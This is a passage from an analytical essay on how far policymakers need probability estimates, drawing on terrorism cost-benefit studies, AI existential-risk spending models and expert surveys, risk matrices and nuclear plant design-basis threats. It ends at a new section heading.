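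Mueller and Stewart's reply about nuclear attacks is stronger. They argue that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should pay for tracking nuclear material and for undercover operations against people who try to sell it. Most of the $75 billion goes to measures that would hardly help against a nuclear bomb. If those measures remove 1 per cent of the nuclear risk rather than 50 per cent, the bomb at Grand Central would have to be a threat every eight months to justify them. A very severe scenario can't justify a measure that would do little to prevent it or limit the harm.

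### How much would a border rule have to achieve?

An analyst who has some estimate of the attack rate can work out how effective a measure must be to justify its cost. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) did this for a proposed rule requiring US citizens who enter the country by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or an approved card. To break even, the rule would have to prevent a share of terrorism losses equal to its yearly cost divided by the average yearly loss.

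The details are in an earlier working paper, LaTourrette and Willis (2007), *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The border agency's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year, including documents and trips people would no longer make. LaTourrette and Willis estimated the losses with an insurance-industry model of dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. Its probabilities come from experts who judge, twice a year, what terrorists intend and are able to do.

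The model's standard estimate is an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion of property damage a year. Depending on how LaTourrette and Willis valued deaths and injuries, the total loss was mostly between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion, so the rule would have to remove 7 to 13 per cent of all terrorism risk in the country to justify its cost. When they halved the risk estimate, the required reduction rose to 14 to 26 per cent, and when they doubled it, the required reduction fell to 3.5 to 6.6 per cent. An official who doubts that document checks could remove even 3.5 per cent can reject the rule at all three levels of risk.

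Halving and doubling seems too narrow a range for something so uncertain. An average of 450 deaths a year is far above the 19 deaths in twelve years that Mueller and Stewart counted. That average could still be right if most of the risk comes from rare catastrophes, such as one attack a century that kills 45,000 people. But if the figure is ten times too high, the average loss is between $270 million and $520 million a year. At the bottom of that range, the rule would cost more than it saved even if it ended terrorism.

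LaTourrette and Willis also tried using a single scenario. The average loss across the 740 nuclear attacks in the model is $42 billion, so the rule, which they assumed here would cost $425 million a year, would be worth having if it prevented one such attack every 100 years. For the most damaging attack, at $625 billion, it would need to prevent only one every 1,400 years. But if terrorists would succeed only once in 10,000 years without the rule, it could not prevent enough attacks to meet either standard. LaTourrette and Willis thought single scenarios were better suited to measures against one weapon or target. A single scenario also can't show attackers switching to a different kind of attack.

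Mueller and Stewart want officials to be risk neutral, which means judging a measure by its average effect. LaTourrette and Willis disagree, and think a government might reasonably pay more than the average benefit to avoid an irreversible catastrophe. But even an official who would pay ten times the average loss to avoid a disaster needs the disaster's probability to calculate that average.

### When only the ratio matters

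Some decisions depend on how likely large events are compared with small ones. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. In *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance*, Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2007) compared the Act with other options, including having no programme, using methods meant for decisions under considerable uncertainty.

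Under the terrorism insurance programme, the government starts to pay once an insurer has covered a set amount, the deductible, and a $100 billion cap is meant to limit insured losses, according to Insurance Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007). Insurance Journal reported that the programme usually saves taxpayers money in conventional attacks with losses below $40 billion. Without the programme, fewer property owners would have insurance, and the government would end up compensating more of them after an attack.

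Whether the programme saves taxpayers money on average depends on how common larger attacks are relative to smaller ones. Suppose it saves them $2 billion in each smaller attack and costs them an extra $20 billion in each larger one. It then saves money on average if smaller attacks are more than ten times as common as larger ones. One forecaster might expect a smaller attack every ten years and another every hundred years, but both can support the programme if they agree that the ratio is above ten. Dixon and colleagues found that the programme can reduce average costs to taxpayers, but this finding depends on their assumption that large attacks are far less likely than small ones.

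*Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the TRIA programme does not deal effectively with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks. Insurers were unsure whether they would have to pay for losses above the cap. Lempert recommended a firmer cap and a lower deductible, which he called a "robust strategy" for dealing with that uncertainty.

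### How much should people spend to reduce AI's existential risk?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, for example by helping someone design a virus or by acting against humans itself. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated what it would be worth paying to reduce this existential risk, assuming that people will develop the technology anyway.

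In his model, a typical person chooses between consuming income now and spending some of it to lower a one-time risk of death at the end of a period, which he sets at ten years. If x is the amount spent, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. The best amount is where the last dollar is worth as much spent on reducing the risk as on consumption. If s is the share of income spent, this gives:

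s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, both of which he regards as cautious. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. Jones multiplies the three figures, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, and gets 1.8 per cent of national income (GDP).

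His full model gives a much higher answer of 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. That is about $13,400 a year for each American, and it would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The answer is higher mainly because effectiveness is 0.275 in the full model rather than 0.01. In the full model, Jones assumes that money can remove half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. He presents no data for either assumption, but tests others. The table shows how the answer changes when he varies one input at a time.

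| Input (baseline) | Lower value | Best spending | Higher value | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Share of risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10m) | $5m | 8.3% | $15m | 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

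Two results may look odd. The best amount to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent if spending removes risk very quickly, because people sooner reach the point where spending more isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 20 years away, people can spread the cost over more years. Jones's baseline ignores future generations, and counting one the same size as the present population raises the best amount to 29.5 per cent.

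Everyone dies in every row, so the scenario is equally severe, but the recommended spending differs several-fold and can also be zero. With his other inputs at baseline, his equation gives zero spending if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 per cent. That threshold would rise to nearly 8 per cent if money could remove only a tenth of the risk, and a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of that tenth.

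Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose, including a risk of 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

A particular safety measure may be worth buying even when the model gives a result of zero. The model treats all spending as a single programme, and its formula limits how much the first dollar can achieve. A cheap measure could achieve more per dollar than that, just as cockpit doors can be worth their cost when the whole $75 billion is not.

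### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates like those Jones uses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. They write that without records or a theory, forecasters can only guess.

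Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of them gave 1 per cent or more, and another quarter gave figures close to zero.

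Jones cites a later survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Narayanan and Kapoor give such surveys little weight, partly because the researchers who choose to reply may be more worried than those who don't.

These differences have large effects in Jones's model. The table shows the solutions to his equation using the tournament's figures and his other baseline inputs. The third column shows the results if all the risk up to 2100 falls within the next ten years, and the last column shows the results if that risk is spread evenly.

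| Forecast | Risk by 2100 | Best spending if the risk all falls in ten years | Best spending this decade if it is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 41% of GDP | 21% of GDP |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 27% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 5% | 0% |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.6% | 0% |

So forecasters who agree on the risk by 2100 could still disagree about whether to spend anything this decade.

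Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would outscore the second. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent record.

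This is a good reason not to treat any single figure as accurate, but policymakers may still be able to use the range. Both medians in the tournament are well above 0.01 per cent, so if a measure would break even at that chance of extinction by 2100, officials don't need to know which group is right. The disagreement does matter for a programme as large as the one in Jones's baseline.

A reader of the essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, or that such restrictions would probably increase the danger. The objection seems right as a point about consequences. Doing nothing is the better choice only if the probability is below the break-even point. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a prediction about an event with no precedent.

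Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for treating the two sides unequally. They think a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify it to those who reasonably disagree, so whoever wants a restriction has to prove the case for it. This principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing certain AI models, which would heavily burden particular companies and users. It is a weaker reason to refuse to fund safety research, which costs each taxpayer a little and forbids nothing.

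A second reader pointed out that the risk from AI without protection is hard to define, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To value a measure, an analyst needs the probability of harm without it. For an asteroid, that is the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask, and it is unclear which of that work to leave out of the estimate. Mueller and Stewart had similar difficulty imagining a United States with no security at all. To decide whether to fund one extra measure, though, an analyst can take existing work as given and estimate what the measure would add. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that the difficulty makes a probabilistic approach useless for AI.

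### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. One example is the hospital backup system that paid for itself by preventing everyday computer failures. Officials can often estimate such benefits from records, and people who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree to pay for them.

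However, this rule excludes even a cheap measure if its only benefit is to reduce the loss from the catastrophe. Suppose two measures each cost $10 million a year, and the catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss. The first measure has $12 million a year of everyday benefits and would prevent 1 per cent of the loss. The second, which the rule excludes, has no everyday benefits but would prevent 20 per cent of the loss.

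| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Net benefit of the first measure | Net benefit of the second measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.01m | −$9.8m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3m | $10m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $12m | $190m |

An official following the rule always accepts the first measure and rejects the second. If the chance is one in a million, this is right. But the second measure is worth buying if the chance is above 1 in 20,000 a year. An official who rejects it because the risk might be negligible is acting as if the probability were close to zero.

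The first reader also suggested checking that policies do more good than harm if the risk is high. The first measure passes that check too, with a net benefit of $12 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000, but it would leave 99 per cent of the loss in place. A government could buy every measure that pays for itself in ordinary years and still spend far too little.

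## Which risk should come first?

A government rarely has enough money for every protective measure that is worth its cost, so officials have to choose which risks to deal with first. To do that, they need to consider how likely each event is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose one event would cause a $10 billion loss and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, while another would cause a $1 billion loss and has a 2 per cent chance. Preventing either one would cost $5 million a year. Spending the money on the smaller event would avert an average loss of $20 million a year, compared with $10 million for the larger one, so the smaller one should come first.

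The larger loss is ten times as big, so the official only has to judge whether the smaller event is more than ten times as likely. If it is, it comes first. If both events were a hundred times less likely, the average annual losses would be $100,000 and $200,000, and the smaller event would still come first, but neither measure would be worth $5 million a year. The official can therefore rank the two risks using the ratio of their probabilities, but needs the actual probabilities to decide whether to spend money on either.

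The break-even ratio changes if one measure works better than the other. If the money would prevent 20 per cent of the larger loss or 80 per cent of the smaller one, the smaller event comes first once it is more than 2.5 times as likely as the larger one.

The ratio of two probabilities can be easier to judge than either probability, because some unknowns affect both events equally. Experts may have no idea how often terrorists will attempt a biological attack, yet agree that those who do are five times as likely to choose one pathogen as another. The number of attempts then doesn't affect the comparison between pathogens, though it would affect a comparison between a biological attack and a flood. If the probabilities of the attack and the flood could each be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100.

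Severity can sometimes settle the order. If the worse event is at least as likely as the other, and the money works equally well against both, the worse event comes first. The same is true if one loss is 10,000 times the other and nobody thinks the smaller event is more than 1,000 times as likely.

### Ranking 28 pathogens

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, partly to guide spending on defences. The Department of Homeland Security finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, ranking 28 pathogens by the risk that terrorists would use them. A committee of outside experts reviewed the method in the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007).

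The department's contractor, Battelle, used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The tree had up to 17 steps, starting with the terrorists' motives, then covering how they might acquire, produce and transport the pathogen, and ending with the attack and the response. The branches at the step for choosing a target included a large open building, a water supply and a letter.

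Each path through the tree is one scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a certain pathogen, a 20 per cent chance of then producing it, and a 50 per cent chance of then picking an indoor target. That part of the path has a probability of 1 per cent. The analysts combined each scenario's probability with its deaths, illnesses and economic losses. The tree had millions of paths, so Battelle worked from a sample of them.

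The analysts got most of the probabilities by asking experts, because there were so few past attacks to count. The committee thought such estimates would always be problematic, but its more basic objection was that the tree gave each choice a fixed probability. Fixed probabilities may suit the parts of a nuclear reactor, but terrorists change their plans when they see new defences or when part of a plot fails.

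A risk ranking can go out of date because the government acted on it. *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of a National Academies committee's 2008 final report, noted that the United States had very publicly stockpiled smallpox vaccine. The committee therefore thought a rational terrorist was unlikely to choose smallpox over an attack that was no harder and would do more damage. An estimate of the chance of a smallpox attack made before the stockpile existed would have been too high afterwards, and estimates for some other pathogens might have been too low.

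The committee also criticised the analysts for dividing the risk of each pathogen by the average for all 28, a step called normalisation. The National Research Council pointed out that this discards the actual size of the risk and makes most decisions about resources difficult. An official with a fixed budget for vaccines can still use normalised figures to choose between two pathogens, if the vaccines cost the same and work equally well. But the figures would be exactly the same if every pathogen were a thousand times less dangerous, so the official can't use them to decide how big the budget should be, or whether to spend it on flood defences instead.

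In its final report, the committee said the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The department said it was acting on most of the recommendations. In the National Research Council's 2010 review of the department's risk analysis, another committee found this response too limited. The department still planned to estimate attackers' choices as probabilities, and its proposals would do little to simplify the model, which only Battelle could run. The 2010 committee had "serious doubts" about whether the model was useful or reliable.

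The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys drugs and vaccines for use after a biological attack, was one of the main intended users, but it had already declined to rely on the 2006 or 2008 results. It had received a document without the software or the main data, so its staff could not test how changing an assumption affected the results. A Homeland Security representative replied that other customers, including the Department of Defense and the Food and Drug Administration, were satisfied.

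The health officials wanted, for instance, to group all the attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe. This would have reduced their need for probabilities. If a stock of ventilators would be equally useful against ten pathogens, officials don't have to know which of the ten is most likely. They need only the chance that terrorists use any of them, which they can compare with the chance of an attack where ventilators wouldn't help.

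### What could replace the attackers' probabilities?

The 2007 committee suggested several ways to supplement or replace the experts' probabilities. A "red team" of people who know the technology and how attackers choose targets can play the terrorists. Analysts can also model which attack would best serve the attacker's aims. In attacker-defender studies, the defender looks for the strategy that limits the harm from an attacker who knows the defences and does as much damage as possible.

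Suppose three pathogens would cause losses of $10 billion, $8 billion and $3 billion, and a vaccine would cut the loss from any of them to $2 billion. If the government can afford only one vaccine, it should choose the one for the $10 billion pathogen, because the worst attack would then cost $8 billion. Either of the other vaccines would leave the worst case at $10 billion. If it can afford two, it should cover the $10 billion and $8 billion pathogens, which lowers the worst case to $3 billion.

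The defender reaches this answer without a probability, but only by assuming that the attacker can use all three pathogens. If one group in a thousand could produce the $10 billion pathogen and almost any group could produce the $8 billion one, the government would probably do better to buy the vaccine for the $8 billion pathogen. To account for this, the analyst has to judge how likely attackers are to be able to produce each pathogen. The model also assumes that an attack will happen, so it doesn't help the government choose between vaccines and flood defences.

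The department kept the probabilities and planned to improve them by using a university research centre's expertise to question experts better. This would not have met the committee's objection, because even a careful estimate of what terrorists will do this year can be wrong once the terrorists see the new defences. It seems more promising to use the attacker models to revise the probabilities each time the defences change. The 2007 committee encouraged the department to build on its existing model and did not reject probabilities altogether.

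### Sharing out money between cities

Officials who divide a fixed security budget among cities need to know only each city's share of the total risk. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied how the Department of Homeland Security could estimate those shares when models of terrorism disagreed. They looked for a set of shares that would not badly underestimate any city's risk, whichever model turned out to be right.

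"Estimating Terrorism Risk", a 2005 RAND report, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security build models of many possible attacks. Until it had reliable ones, the department was advised to rank cities by population multiplied by population density, rather than by population alone. If two cities each have a million people but one covers a quarter of the area, the denser city scores four times as high. The score roughly reflects likelihood as well as severity, since attackers who want many casualties may prefer crowded places. The report also warned that a city's share of the risk is not necessarily the share of the money it should get. A city with half of the country's risk might already have so many guards that another million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

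The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gave out more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008. It used some form of risk analysis in programmes that covered over half of its grant money. The National Research Council found that in most of these programmes, the threat of attack made up 20 per cent of the risk score and the consequences 80 per cent. FEMA did not have the staff to assess how vulnerable each applicant was, so it gave them all the same vulnerability score.

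Adding weighted scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one city scores 10 for threat and 100 for consequences, and another scores 100 for threat and 50 for consequences. If officials add the scores using FEMA's weights, 20 percent for threat and 80 percent for consequences, the first city ranks higher, by 82 to 60. But if the threat score is proportional to the chance of an attack, they should multiply the scores, and the second city ranks higher, by 5,000 to 1,000.

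FEMA cut the weight of threat in its formula to 10 per cent for some programmes, partly so the results would depend less on assumptions about which attacks might happen. But a formula that gives threat so little weight works well only if the threat is similar everywhere. The Council found that the formula came close to ranking places by population, and said FEMA should be open about this.

The department also used severity to decide which chemical plants to regulate. More than 29,000 sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals filled in a short questionnaire, and officials classed about 6,400 as high-risk, based almost entirely on how many people an attack could hurt. This seems a sensible first step, because a site where an attack would harm nobody does not need an inspector, however likely the attack is. Using casualties alone to decide which of the 6,400 to inspect first is harder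 to justify, especially as the programme had only 20 inspectors at the time.

### Terrorism or floods?

A department that deals with both terrorists and hurricanes has to decide how much to spend on each. One of its working papers drew on an informal poll of risk analysts and concluded that the two kinds of risk could be compared, but the National Research Council advised against combining them in a single measure. There are few past attacks to count, and nobody has a good way to measure the social effects of terrorism.

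What analysts measure can also change the order. If they count only money and lives, terrorism tends to rank well below natural hazards and accidents, and the National Research Council thought this left out "the terror of terrorism". Someone who thinks fear and social disruption make an attack five times as bad as its deaths and damage alone would rank it above floods at one-fifth of the probability otherwise needed.

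The Council recommended comparing the risks side by side, without forcing them onto one scale. Officials would then find options that were good enough for the different groups affected, and the department's leaders would choose between them. But leaders who choose by judgement are still making assumptions about likelihood. If they spend $5 million a year to prevent a $1 billion flood when the same money would have prevented a $10 billion attack, and they care only about average losses, they are acting as if the flood is more than ten times as likely. Calculating that ratio would help them check whether they believe it.

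The Council was more hopeful about comparing measures that work against several risks. Public health laboratories and trained epidemiologists help in both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, so the ratio of the two likelihoods matters much less. Suppose a laboratory network would avert $500 million of losses in either event. If a natural outbreak has a 5 per cent chance each year, the network averts an average of $25 million a year from outbreaks. Including an attack with an annual chance of 0.01 or 0.1 per cent raises that average by only $50,000 or $500,000.

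Even when officials can put a number on every risk, they may trust the resulting ranking too much. The department showed the Council an invented example in which new security measures raised a protection score for part of Chicago from 52.48 to 68.78. It described this as a 31.06 per cent fall in vulnerability. If each score could be wrong by 20 per cent, the real score might have fallen from 63 to 55.

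### The UK's risk matrix

The UK government compares terrorism, floods, pandemics and other dangers in its National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk. They place each scenario on a grid by impact and likelihood, and also use it to test whether the country could respond.

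The grid has five bands of likelihood: under 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and over 25 per cent. The figure is the chance over two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and over five years for other risks. A shorter period makes sense for attackers, whose plans can change quickly, but it makes the bands harder to compare. A malicious risk with a 0.9 per cent chance over two years falls in the second-lowest band. If the danger stayed the same for five years, its chance would be about 2.2 per cent, which is in the next band up.

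The bands are so wide that differences in likelihood within one band could change which risk should come first. Two risks in the same middle band can differ in likelihood by a factor of almost five. The lowest band has no lower limit, so it includes both an event with a 0.1 per cent chance and one with a 0.0001 per cent chance, though the first is a thousand times as likely. If the less likely event would do a hundred times as much damage, the likelier one should still come first, assuming that money works equally well against both, but an official who looks only at the grid would probably choose the more damaging one.

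The position of a risk also depends on which version of it officials choose as their scenario. Suppose a flood has a 10 per cent chance over five years of costing more than £1 billion, and a 0.5 per cent chance of costing more than £20 billion. Officials who choose the £1 billion flood will place the risk two likelihood bands higher than officials who choose the £20 billion flood. Each scenario shows only part of the risk, and the National Academies describe a fuller way to show it, the exceedance-probability curve, which gives the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount.

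### Does ranking by preparedness avoid likelihood?

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the UK method for the government. In *Building resilience* (2023), it advised prioritising risks by impact and preparedness, with "less focus on likelihood". There is a good case for this, because probability estimates for rare disasters are often poor, and officials who see a very low probability may stop preparing for an event that would overwhelm the country.

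One way to follow the advice is to rank risks by preparedness gap, meaning the difference between what a scenario would require and what is available. Here are three made-up scenarios:

| Scenario | People needing treatment | Places available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Chemical attack | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Train crash | 400 | 600 | None |

The flood is the most severe, but the chemical attack has the largest gap. Officials can find the gaps with sufficiency tests, without knowing how likely either event is, and the gaps are more useful than a ranking by severity. The train crash is not a reason to add places, because more places would not help anyone.

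Officials can rank risks by gap without estimating likelihood, but they need to compare likelihoods when they decide which gap to pay to close. Suppose £10 million would provide either the 500 extra treatment places needed in a flood or the 2,000 needed in a chemical attack, and treatment helps each patient equally. If the flood is more than four times as likely as the attack, the money should go to the flood places. This is the same calculation as for the $10 billion and $1 billion losses, with the gap in place of the loss.

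The government doesn't need to rank the risks if it has already set aside £20 million for these gaps, because it can close both. The likelihoods can also matter less if one purchase helps with several scenarios. For example, a mobile hospital that could treat flood victims and people exposed to chemicals would reduce both gaps.

Officials also judge likelihood when they write the scenarios. If they imagined a chemical attack with 30,000 casualties, its gap would be 29,000 places, and it would dominate any ranking. The word "reasonable" in "reasonable worst-case scenario" is meant to prevent this, but deciding what is "reasonable", or "credible", requires a judgement about likelihood. Officials who pay less attention to likelihood when ranking the risks therefore have to judge it more carefully when choosing the scenarios.

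### How experts ranked the risks from AI

The UK government treats AI mainly as a long-running risk rather than a single event, so the grid is little help in ranking the dangers from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 of these dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

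The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues scored the levels from 1 to 5 and ranked the risks by their average score.

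The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average scores without new protections.

| Risk | Average score | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
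| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts did not rate likelihood and severity separately, and the average score mixes the two. Competition shares the top score, but it would have come fourth if the risks were ranked by the chance of catastrophe. False information scores close to the others because the experts expected it to do more harm in the cases short of catastrophe. Without the catastrophic level, its average score is about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

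The average score is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, and another has an equal chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have an average score of 3. But the loss from the first is at most $100 million, while the average loss from the second is at least $50 billion. This happens because each step up the scale adds one point to the score but multiplies the financial loss by roughly 100 or more. For anyone who wants to reduce the average loss, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than the score. It is still a crude one, because the catastrophic level includes both a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity.

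The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable than about how bad the harm would be. On severity, they differed most over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The 95 per cent interval for the average estimate is 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information. The intervals overlap, so even the difference between the highest and lowest figures in the table is not completely certain.

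When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but false information was not in the top five. Relying too much on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by average score. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things that the severity scale didn't measure, or that some risks were easier to bring to mind.

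The experts may also have overestimated the chance of catastrophe. They were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. If they all exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the ratios between risks, and therefore their order, would still be right. But each expert rated only the subjects they said they knew, so a different group judged each risk. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions people can't explain. If people who study weapons exaggerate the risk in their subject more than people who study false information do, the order could be wrong too.

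A funder needs to know how much the money would reduce each risk. Concentration of power has a higher chance of catastrophe than competition does, but practical efforts lower that chance by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for competition. So if the two catastrophes would be equally bad and the efforts cost the same, competition should come first. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what the efforts would cost, and different experts may have imagined different policies. If reducing the risk from competition cost twice as much, the money would do more good against concentration of power.

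## Are the safeguards strong enough?

A site's owner can check whether its defences would hold against a specified attacker without knowing how often such attackers come. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, describes an attack that each plant must be ready for, called the design-basis threat. The operator then has to show that its guards, barriers and alarms are good enough. The NRC says such threats have been part of the regulations since 1979.

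eCFR's public *Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives who are willing to die. They may come in several groups, by land or water, with a vehicle bomb and help from someone inside the plant. The text doesn't give the number of attackers or the probability of an attack. A more detailed version, which the NRC keeps from the public, specifies the number.

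According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for Congress, plants must stop these attackers from disabling the equipment that prevents a release of radiation. They do not strictly have to defeat the attackers, because that might require private guards to use offensive tactics that the law forbids.

### The timing test

Whether a plant's safeguards would stop a given attack doesn't depend on whether such attacks come once a decade or once in a million years. Suppose sensors detect intruders at the fence, who then need 12 minutes to get through the barriers and disable a vital pump. Guards strong enough to stop them arrive in 9 minutes, so the site passes with 3 minutes to spare. If better-equipped intruders needed only 7 minutes, they would finish 2 minutes before the guards arrived, and the site would fail.

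The operator could fix the failure with a barrier that delays the better-equipped group by 3 more minutes, or with a closer guard post that cuts the response time to 6 minutes. It can choose the cheaper one without estimating the chance of an attack, because the regulator has already decided that the site must withstand these intruders.

Only the delay after detection gives guards time to respond. If intruders who need 12 minutes are detected after 4, they need 8 more, and guards who take 9 minutes will arrive a minute late. If the guards depend on sensors that miss one intrusion in ten, the site will fail to stop at least one in ten. The NRC (2007) requires operators to defend against the specified threat "with high assurance", a phrase that does not set a percentage.

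Inspectors stage mock attacks to check this in practice. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that a 2005 law required them at each plant every three years. A typical inspection has three mock attacks over three days, and the attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design-basis threat. If a site stops all three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, judging from these exercises alone. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from other evidence, such as timing how long each barrier delays attackers and testing each alarm separately.

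### What a passed test can miss

Real attackers look for the weakest route. If a second route to the pump takes 8 minutes, a site that tested only the 12-minute route has overestimated how long attackers need. The best solution is to time every route to every vital target and judge the site by the shortest. NRC inspectors do something similar by sending mock attackers after "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment an attacker would have to disable to cause a release.

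This works for routes that engineers can list, but not for a kind of attack that the regulator has left out. The design-basis threat that GAO examined did not include an air attack, though plants still had to take readily available steps to limit the damage from one.

Another difficulty is that attackers can't always be ranked from weak to strong. When the NRC revised the threat in 2003, three of its commissioners wanted to reduce the weight of weapons and explosives each attacker would carry, and called for more study of questions such as whether a heavier load would make attackers less mobile. Suppose a lightly armed group needs 7 minutes to succeed and five guards can stop it, while a heavily armed group needs 12 minutes and it takes fifteen guards to stop it. A site where five guards arrive in 6 minutes and the other ten in 14 would stop only the light group, while a site where all fifteen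 arrive in 9 minutes would stop only the heavy one. Neither group is a bounding scenario for the other, so each site should be tested against both.

The assumptions behind a pass may also be false. Before one mock attack that the auditors watched, information about the scenario leaked, which may have improved the guards' performance. At another plant, inspectors found detection equipment that did not work properly. Secrecy and routine inspections help with such problems, and so does knowing how large an error would turn a pass into a failure. The site with 3 minutes to spare still passes if its guards are 2 minutes late, but fails if a blocked road delays them by 4. According to GAO, the NRC had recently approved an option under which plants that clearly succeed in the first two mock attacks can face one stronger than the design-basis threat. Such a test can show whether a plant has a margin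 or has only just passed.

### Can an agency skip the analysis because it has no probability?

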